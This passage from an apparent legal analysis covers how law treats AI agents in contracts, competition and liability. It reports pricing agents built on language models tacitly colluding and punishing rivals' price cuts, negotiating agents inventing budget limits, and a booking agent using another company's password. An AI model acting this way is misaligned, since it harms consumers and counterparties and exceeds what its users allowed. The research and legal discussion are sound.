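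The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) agreed that the case would have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. It also quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts could find the governing mind of a robot because they were used to doing so for companies. The comparison helps little, because a court finds a company's mind by looking for the people who run it. Looking for the people who run the trading program leads back to the programmer, who still knew nothing.

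The firm would have more trouble the second time. Its staff would see the first windfall in the accounts, and if they understood the cause and left the program running, their knowledge would count against the firm, as would wilful blindness. But a firm that merely takes little interest in how its program makes money might learn nothing, so this rule, like the knowledge requirement in hacking law, gives companies a reason not to investigate.

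Mance's test avoids this because it doesn't depend on what the programmer foresaw. Any reasonable trader would recognise a price of 250 times the market rate as an error. The test would protect a victim less if the program had learned to detect small mistakes from patterns across thousands of orders. No human trader would notice such mistakes, so the contracts would stand even though the program had singled out the mistaken buyers.

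### The UN model law

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries may enact in whole or in part. It defines an "automated system" by capability, as a computer system that can carry out actions without a person having to review them or step in. Contracts made through such a system are valid despite the lack of human review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to carry them out.

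The model law also covers unexpected actions. In outline, one party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the first party knew, or should have known, that the other could not reasonably have expected it. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The rule would probably have helped them if a judge asked, as Mance did, what B2C2 should have realised about the trades themselves. If the judge asked only what Boonen should have realised when he wrote the code, B2C2 might still have won. Even so, the rule is an improvement for cases like the learning trader, because it is about what one party could expect from the deal and doesn't require anyone to have planned to exploit a mistake.

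### An agent defined by permission

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a different kind of definition in a bill he introduced in July 2026. The bill would require large online platforms to let in software that shops or manages accounts for their users. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act* (Senator Warner's office, 2026), calls such software a "custodial user agent". It must be "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with the platform on the user's behalf in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". By contrast, the office's summary of the bill, also titled *AI AGENT Act*, describes AI agents in general by what they can do, such as perceive their environment and make decisions with minimal human oversight.

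The draft's definition depends on neither ability nor understanding. It resembles the Restatement's idea of agency, except that only the user has to consent. The bill then imposes duties similar to an agent's. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that these agents and their providers could not manage a user's affairs for their own benefit at her expense, or act against her directions or expectations. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep records of what they did. Platforms with at least 50 million American users would have to admit these agents.

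Making good conduct part of a definition is usually risky, because software that behaves badly can fall outside it. An agent with no documented limits would not be a custodial user agent, so it would not owe these duties. But it would also lose its right to enter the platforms, so most companies would want their software to qualify. Makers of driver-assistance systems had the opposite incentive, because a car that counted as autonomous brought them only extra obligations.

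There is still a way around the bill because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user, as Perplexity's agent did on Amazon. The bill also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if the agent goes beyond its instructions. The traveller with the $2,000 hotel room would have a record of what her agent did and a regulator to complain to, but she might still have to pay for the room.

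## Price-fixing by algorithms without an agreement

Contract law lets two programs bind their owners to a deal that no person has read, but an agreement between companies is harder to establish under competition law, at least when the supposed agreement is to fix prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that California's main competition statute has a similar reach. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, but without a formal deal.

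In 1946 the US Supreme Court described the agreement prosecutors must prove as a common understanding or "a meeting of minds". European judges look for a "concurrence of wills" or, for a concerted practice, some direct or indirect contact between the rivals. Judges can infer all of this from circumstances, but they are still inferring that people at one company had an understanding with people at another, so they are in effect applying a genuineness test to the companies' staff.

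Parallel pricing is generally lawful when there is no understanding between the sellers. If one petrol station raises its price by 3p, and the station across the road sees the sign and does the same, drivers pay more but neither station has broken the law. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut.

### Two sellers and a thousand shoppers

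Suppose two companies sell rival phone chargers that cost them £10 each, and 1,000 people a week think about buying one. The figures below use a demand formula, scaled up to pounds and shoppers, from the best-known experiment on this subject, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

| Outcome | Price | Each seller sells | Each seller's weekly profit | Shoppers who buy nothing |
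|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | £14.73 | 471 | £2,230 | 57 |
| Common result with learning programs | £17.80 | 414 | £3,230 | 172 |
| Monopoly | £19.25 | 365 | £3,375 | 270 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more that week by changing only its own price. This price is above cost because the chargers differ a little and some shoppers prefer one over the other. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both companies would charge.

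At £17.80, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. If one cut its price to about £16.05, it would sell 587 chargers and earn about £3,550 that week, while its rival's profit would fall to about £2,275. If both kept undercutting each other, the price would fall towards £14.73. The price can stay at £17.80 without an agreement, but only if a seller that cut its price would lose more in later weeks than it gained in the first. At £17.80, 828 buyers pay £3.07 more than they would under competition, and another 115 people go without a charger.

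### How the programs learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple programs would reach such an outcome by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how good each action has turned out to be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices, so the table had 3,375 cells. After each period the program updated one cell:

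new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (this period's profit + δ × best value available next period)

α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value. They had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

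The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion, so 0 per cent means competitive profits and 100 per cent means monopoly profits. In the charger example, a price of £17.80 gives the sellers about 87 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues write that high prices are not "genuine proof of collusion", because the programs might just have been bad at finding profitable price cuts. So once the prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its price from the equivalent of £17.80 to about £15.40 in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that had been forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

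Two further checks support this interpretation. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a rival's price cut, priced almost competitively. Programs that placed little weight on future profits gained only about 16 per cent, much of which came from the limited list of prices they could choose from.

Economists distinguish genuine collusion from the appearance of it by how a seller would respond to a price cut. They can apply this test to a program without deciding whether the program understands anything. Competition lawyers, however, use the word "collusion" for something that has to happen between people.

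The experiment's main weakness is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices daily and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute. The programs began raising prices much earlier, but few companies would accept a long period of random pricing first.

### Sellers that need no training

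Language models remove that obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated sellers in a similar market an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Every period, each agent received past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. The researchers told the agents in everyday language to maximise the user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, price wars or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

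The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator could hardly ban an instruction to avoid unprofitable actions.

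Fish and colleagues read the agents' plans to find out why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasons may also have little to do with its choices, so the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices, though it doesn't show that they are the main cause. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, which fits a pattern of punishment.

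In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues found that the result also holds with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the sellers use different kinds of pricing agent. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found something similar when sellers of several products choose how much to supply. The agents divided the market among themselves without being told to.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most of these studies pair identical or nearly identical agents in very simplified markets, while real companies use different models, instructions and information. The check with different agents answers part of this objection. But two sellers who see each other's prices every period are in an unusually good position to collude, and language-model pricing is too new for researchers to have much data from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that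 companies that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than others. The faster increase could come from collusion, or from software that is good at working out what customers will pay.

### Why knowledge makes no difference

In hacking law, a company that discovers what its agents are doing may become guilty if it lets them continue. The charger companies don't face this risk, because price-fixing requires an agreement. A manager could read the logs, see that her program punishes every price cut, and intend to profit from it, but she still wouldn't have agreed with anyone.

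An as-if test would not make a seller who uses these programs liable, because two human pricing managers who did exactly what the programs did, without ever being in contact, would be engaging in lawful parallel pricing. The ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, and the programs never made one. This gap in the law is much older than AI and also lets human sellers escape the ban.

Buyers may lose more from the law's requirement of an agreement when programs set prices, because programs may collude more reliably than people. Calvano's programs captured 64 per cent of the possible gain from collusion with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though in some later experiments groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

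Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, warned companies in a 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues quote, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning is sensible for a company whose software might be passing messages to a rival, but it doesn't make it an offence to match a rival's prices independently. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court held that the agency could not condemn practices that companies had adopted independently unless it also showed something more, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason (wanting to make a profit counts as one).

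### RealPage and shared software

The most prominent cases have involved sellers who used the same pricing service, so courts have had contracts to read and people to question. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords "agree to share with RealPage nonpublic, competitively sensitive information" to train and run the software (quoted by Common Dreams). On this theory, the landlords made the agreement when they signed up and handed over their data, so it doesn't matter what the algorithm understood.

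The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*, RealPage would have to stop its software from using competitors' private data to set rents and stop training its models on active leases. The department says RealPage also could not conduct market surveys for its pricing products or discuss pricing strategies with groups of landlords. Newsday reported that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. A group of states is still pursuing its own claims, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they argue the federal deal does not resolve those claims.

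Renters did better in their class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether using the same software amounts to an agreement.

One critic quoted by Common Dreams called the federal settlement a sham because "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" That is true if the landlords have agreed to do it. But if each landlord uses its own program to track the rents its rivals advertise, and they share no data or adviser, neither the settlement nor the theory behind the case applies to them.

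### California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so if both charger companies feed each other's advertised prices into the same commercial chatbot, the chatbot may well qualify.

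But using a common algorithm is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy or similar arrangement, or if the user or distributor coerces somebody else into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The charger companies have done neither. A lawyer for their customers could argue that the punishing price cuts are coercion, but a court would be reluctant to treat a low price as a threat. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) doubts that the law prohibits much in practice that wasn't already illegal.

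AB 325 may matter more for its rule on how a lawsuit begins. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that a plaintiff in federal court must generally allege facts that exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. In California, she now only has to allege a plausible conspiracy. That could let her obtain the companies' emails and software, but she would still lose if they showed only that two programs were tracking each other's prices. An earlier draft of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or learned from competitors' private data, even without a conspiracy. Even that ban would not have covered the charger companies, because their prices are public.

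New York went further, but only for housing. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more owners or managers, analyses them and recommends terms to a landlord. The law treats a landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement. Proof that he used the software this way replaces proof of a meeting of minds, though he must still have known, or recklessly disregarded, what kind of software he was using.

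Read literally, this definition covers independent algorithms. A landlord's own program would meet it by copying rents from rivals' websites, analysing them and recommending a rent, because the law doesn't require the data to be private. A court might narrow the definition by holding that "collecting" data "from" owners means getting it directly from them. Otherwise it is over-inclusive, because it would also cover a spreadsheet that averages the rents of two nearby buildings and suggests a figure.

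The law took effect on 15 December 2025 and was the first state ban of its kind, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). RealPage challenged it as a restriction on free speech. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge has since granted a preliminary injunction, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed on that claim. The injunction blocks the attorney general from enforcing part of the law, and she has asked the court to reconsider. The law is the only statute discussed here that plainly requires no meeting of minds, and the injunction is unrelated to that feature.

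Another New York proposal, the Legislature's *New York Preventing the Algorithmic Facilitation of Rental Housing Cartels Act*, defines "consciously parallel pricing coordination" as a tacit agreement between owners. This definition sounds broader, but a landlord could reply that his program is not conscious and that he himself agreed to nothing, even tacitly.

### Ordinary adaptation

The usual objection to a broader rule is that it would punish sellers for responding to rivals' prices, and so stop shops from competing by matching a rival's discount. Fisher (2025) reports supporters' arguments for pricing algorithms. Some evidence suggests that the algorithms make rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better demand forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel price.

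A ban on prices above the competitive level would also be impossible to follow. Calvano and colleagues knew the competitive price because they had written the demand formula, but no real charger company or judge has that formula.

The reply is convincing against rules as broad as these, but less so against a rule aimed at programs that punish price cuts. An investigator can test a copy of a program to see what it would have done if a rival had charged £16.05, much as the researchers did, which she can't do with a human manager. She doesn't need a theory of what the program intends. She would have to look at the whole pattern, though, because ordinary sellers also cut prices when a rival does. After a small cut, Calvano's programs went below it and then climbed back together to the old price. A seller only trying to keep its customers would have little reason to do that.

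Such a test would be hard to run outside a laboratory. Each pair of Calvano's programs settled on its own way of coordinating, so an investigator would probably need both companies' software. With language models, she would also need the exact instructions, since one sentence can change the result. She would have to run the test many times, because the same model doesn't always give the same answer, and a company could change its instructions before she finished.

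## Civil liability and laws that deny AI a mind

A price-fixing case fails if no people reached an understanding, but many civil claims do not depend on what anybody intended. A person who suffers a loss can often recover it by showing that a company was careless or sold a defective product. If software caused the loss, treating the software as mindless tends to work against the company, because nobody can sue a program and the company has no one else to blame.

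### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused.

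In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 for the difference in fares.

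The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's own description of where the airline's argument led, though news reports soon attributed it to the airline. The argument would also have been a bad one for a human clerk, because companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Moffatt would therefore probably have won even if Rivers had treated the chatbot as an employee. Treating it as part of a website simplified the case, since Rivers did not have to consider what the chatbot believed or whether it had authority to speak for the airline.

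Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information. Rivers had no evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. He relied mainly on the contradiction between the two parts of the website, and saw no reason for a customer to check one against the other. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might still have a defence, and the decision does not bind other courts.

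### What AB 316 forbids

California legislators cited the Moffatt case when they considered AB 316, a bill to stop defendants from blaming an autonomous machine. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

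California Civil Code section 1714.46 now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the company that trained a model, a business that adapted it and a customer who ran it. The section's definition of AI, like the OECD's, refers to varying levels of autonomy, so California accepts that machines can be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but the section doesn't address whether they have minds.

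Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that another person or company was partly at fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the original wording would keep such evidence out of court. The Senate clarified this in September 2025.

The exceptions make the ban narrower than it sounds. Suppose the hotel in the earlier example sues the booking agent's maker in California. Although the maker can't argue that the agent decided by itself to use the travel company's password, it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this. The evidence for both arguments would be much the same, namely that the agent acted unprompted.

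AB 316 stops the maker from using that evidence to argue that the software, acting on its own, caused the harm. In negligence law, a deliberate act by an independent person can sometimes break the chain of causation. A builder who carelessly leaves a ladder against a house, for example, may be able to blame the burglar who chose to climb it. Under AB 316, a maker can't blame its software in this way, however much the software's conduct looks like a free choice. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California over the intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI could not blame its agents, but Hugging Face would have to prove something like negligence.

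### Whom people blame

Jurors might well have been open to the defence that AB 316 rules out. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US to read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money. In their second study, each participant read one of three versions, which differed in who chose the goal and who chose the method. Participants then rated the AI and its user separately, on a scale from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

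| Version of the story | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks accounts to get money | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The scores changed sharply when the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In the second version, participants also rated the AI as better able than the user to foresee the loss (69 versus 42), so they seem to have credited it with something like a mind. The paper reports recruiting 159 people, but its group sizes add up to 162, a discrepancy too small to explain these gaps.

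Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. A human who gave the same innocent instruction had scored 51, so participants held a human instructor more responsible than an AI instructor.

In another version, the developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause as the AI, and the user less of a cause than before. Blaming a machine evidently doesn't stop people from blaming the company that made it, which suggests AB 316 may matter more in claims against users than in claims against developers.

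When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's causal score fell from 51 to 25. AB 316 would not prevent a defence lawyer from describing a client's software in the same way, because the lawyer would not have to claim that it had acted autonomously. The participants were not jurors, however. They heard no lawyers or instructions from a judge, and they did not have to divide any damages.

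### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. None of them hired him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Federal laws against discrimination mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" one. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Mobley could proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because he had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

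In this theory, Workday the company is the agent and the software is its tool. Lin blurred this difference slightly when she wrote that the law does not distinguish "between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". But she treated only the company as the employers' agent, consistent with the Restatement's view that a program is an instrument. If the software had been the agent, Mobley would have had nobody to collect damages from.

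Whether a vendor is an agent still depends on what its software does. In Lin's example, an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet "is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire". Workday's tools allegedly do participate by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. This is a capability test, so software can meet it without understanding what a job is.

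Lin was worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who went to a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor isn't their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor discriminated on purpose.

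Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted the discriminatory effect. Knowing about it is not enough. His other claims survived because they rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent, so they don't require anyone to find prejudice in the algorithm.

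The agency theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise each rejection. Lin herself cited customers' lack of tight control as a reason for holding the vendor liable. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the Restatement requires only a right of control, which a principal may never use, and that an agent can exercise its own professional judgment. Employers can switch off or adjust features and override individual results. This is a fair answer if those powers are real, but an employer that can't find out why the software rejected someone may not know when to override it.

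Chang also argues that the theory can survive the Trump administration's withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring. The word "agent" is in the statute, and courts give it its ordinary common-law meaning whether or not a government agency agrees.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that in June 2026 she let claims proceed under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

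On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court could judge agency only job by job. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This could damage the applicants' case, because even a claim that doesn't require proof of intent requires proof that the software caused the disparity. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

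Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer there can't avoid liability by blaming its screening tool, whether or not the tool's vendor is also liable.

### Denying personality and sentience

Some states have gone further and written into law that AI is not a person. Their statutes differ mainly in whom they address and how much else they exclude.

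| Statute or bill | What it denies AI | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Personhood, which it also denies to animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | No rule |
| North Dakota, 2023 | A place in the state's general definition of "person" | No rule |
| Utah, 2024 | Any grant or recognition of legal personhood by a government body | No rule |
| Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 | Sentience, legal personhood, marriage, ownership of property and the management of a company | The owner or user, and the developer if the product is defective |

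The first three statutes change little, since no American court treats software as a person. They mostly guard against a future court or agency that might. Legislators in Idaho and Utah also had campaigns for the rights of nature in mind, and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects. These laws prevent a developer from shifting liability to its own system, but they do not make the developer liable. There is also an obvious way around them, because a company is still a legal person even if software makes all its decisions. Ohio's bill is meant to close this gap by barring AI from management.

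Ohio's bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient, meaning unable to feel or experience anything. Missouri legislators have proposed something similar. If Ohio enacted only the clause on responsibility, without this declaration, an owner would be just as responsible for harm, and an injured person would have no reason to raise sentience.

A legislature also does not need the declaration to deny AI personhood. Legal personhood does not depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it and animals do not. Cruelty laws protect animals without making them persons, so denying AI personhood would not by itself rule out similar protection for AI. A declaration of nonsentience would make such protection harder for a court to justify, though a later legislature could repeal the declaration.

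The declaration could weaken other laws. If Ohio enacted it and later copied California's rules on frontier models, a developer that failed to report a deceptive model could argue that, under Ohio law, AI has no awareness and so can't try "to subvert" its monitoring. A judge should still reject this argument, but it would be stronger there than in California.

The clause on responsibility starts with the owner or user, so read literally, it could make the woman with the booking agent pay for a login she knew nothing about and could not have prevented. AB 316 would at least let her argue that the login was unforeseeable. The maker is better placed to stop its agents from using other people's passwords, but in Ohio it would be liable only if the hotel could prove a defect or carelessness.

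### Carelessness and defects

A California Legislature analysis of AB 316 applies the usual negligence standard to developers and users, who are liable if their unreasonable oversight or deployment of a system causes harm. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour objective standards of this kind for AI generally. Negligence is difficult for a victim to prove because she has to find out what the developer did and show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

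The European Union's new product liability directive removes part of that burden. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a family buys a heating controller that learns from their habits. After an update, it runs the boiler far too hot and the tap water scalds a child. The controller is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account its ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the controller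 was safe when it left the factory, because the manufacturer controlled the update.

The family may still struggle to explain what went wrong inside the controller. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the injury, the court must presume whichever of these the family has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In many EU countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help a company whose model does something no researcher had seen before, although the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour suggests otherwise.

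The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley, even if their cases had arisen in Europe, and it would not compensate the hotel. For most harm caused by office software and AI agents, victims still depend on negligence law, contract law or a specific statute.

### Texas and the developer's intent

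The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI as broadly as California does, but its main prohibitions depend on what the developer or deployer intended. A company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Under the act, a disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate.

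A hiring tool that rejected nearly every applicant over fifty would therefore not violate the act unless the state could show that somebody intended this. The same is true of a chatbot that learned to encourage a suicidal user because agreeing with people had kept them talking. Its developer could truthfully say that it never intended this and that the model had picked up the behaviour in training. In a California negligence case, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing in its defence that the AI had acted on its own, but in Texas the same facts would mean that the developer had not violated the act.

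A reasonable argument for requiring intent is that penalties can reach $200,000 for a single violation, and a small company may be unable to predict everything its model will output. But the act already protects companies that act in good faith by giving them 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims can't use it to claim damages. They can still sue for negligence under Texas law, and a rejected applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under federal law, as Mobley did.

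## Whether the law should ask if a machine really intends

Under Texas law, the intention that matters is the developer's, and Ohio's bill would declare that an AI system cannot feel anything. Neither settles what a court should do when software behaves as if it had a purpose that nobody at the company shared. Some scholars would attribute intention only to human beings, some would also attribute it to software that behaves purposefully, and others would stop asking about it. Nearly all of them want a person or company to pay for harm the software causes, but they disagree about whether talking about machine intentions makes that easier or harder.

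### Keeping intention for people

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement in 2018 on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems. It put "autonomous" in inverted commas because it thought only human beings were autonomous in the ethical sense. In its view, a machine may be highly automated, but people cannot pass their moral responsibility to it.

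In *Of, for, and by the people*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) make a more practical case against giving AI legal personality. They accept that a legislature could grant it, as legislatures have to companies, but think this would be a mistake because an "electronic person" might have no money to take and nobody to punish. A firm could then give it risky work and avoid liability for the damage.

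Some experimental evidence supports the worry that blame moves to the machine. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user much less when the AI itself chose to hack. Osmond and Jego worry similarly about human-sounding language in official guidance.

Firms can also escape blame if the law does not recognize intention in machines. If only people can intend to deceive, nobody committed fraud when the shipping company's agent sent banks false confirmations that no employee knew about. So anyone who wants the law to attribute intention only to people also needs rules, such as AB 316, that stop the company from blaming the machine.

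### Attributing intention by function

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intention has never described anyone's inner life. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to companies, and hold people to contracts they say they signed as a joke. In each case, judges ask whether the law has good reason to treat the conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay would ask the same question about software, then attribute its conduct to the people or companies behind it. The software would have no rights or liability.

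They propose five factors for deciding when to do this:

- how far the system chose its own methods
- whether it kept to its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design led people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was, or how vulnerable its users were

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that current agents fit the first two factors. In the first, they told an agent to build a small web service with a login, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files and similar faults. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never replaced the goal with another. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. The agents also lied without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits.

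The first result is weaker than it sounds, because a thermostat never changes its goal either. Gervais and Nay also had an AI coding agent do most of the design, running and preliminary evaluation of the experiments. The lying matters more, because a company that has read about such experiments can hardly say it was surprised when its own negotiating agent lies, so recklessness is easier to prove.

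Two of the five factors, opacity and risk, have little to do with intention. If a hospital's dosing program makes an error that nobody can explain, both factors strongly support treating the error as intentional, though nothing suggests that the program was pursuing anything. Gervais and Nay would answer that the factors justify treating conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and don't prove that it was. But if so, a judge might do better to say directly why the hospital should pay.

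Functional attribution helps most in civil cases where liability depends on a lie. If an employee invents a budget limit to get a better price, his employer may be liable for the deceit. A company whose AI agent does the same could argue that software has no beliefs and so cannot lie. Functional attribution answers this argument only if courts extend the rules about human agents to programs, which the Restatement treats as instruments.

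The five factors would help a prosecutor much less. Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute a guilty mind to a machine, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They look instead at whether the company was reckless in deploying it, and suggest offences for creating an unjustifiable risk. The American hacking statute requires intentional access, so even if OpenAI's models scored highly on all five factors, the case against OpenAI under that law would be no stronger.

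### Duties for the agent itself

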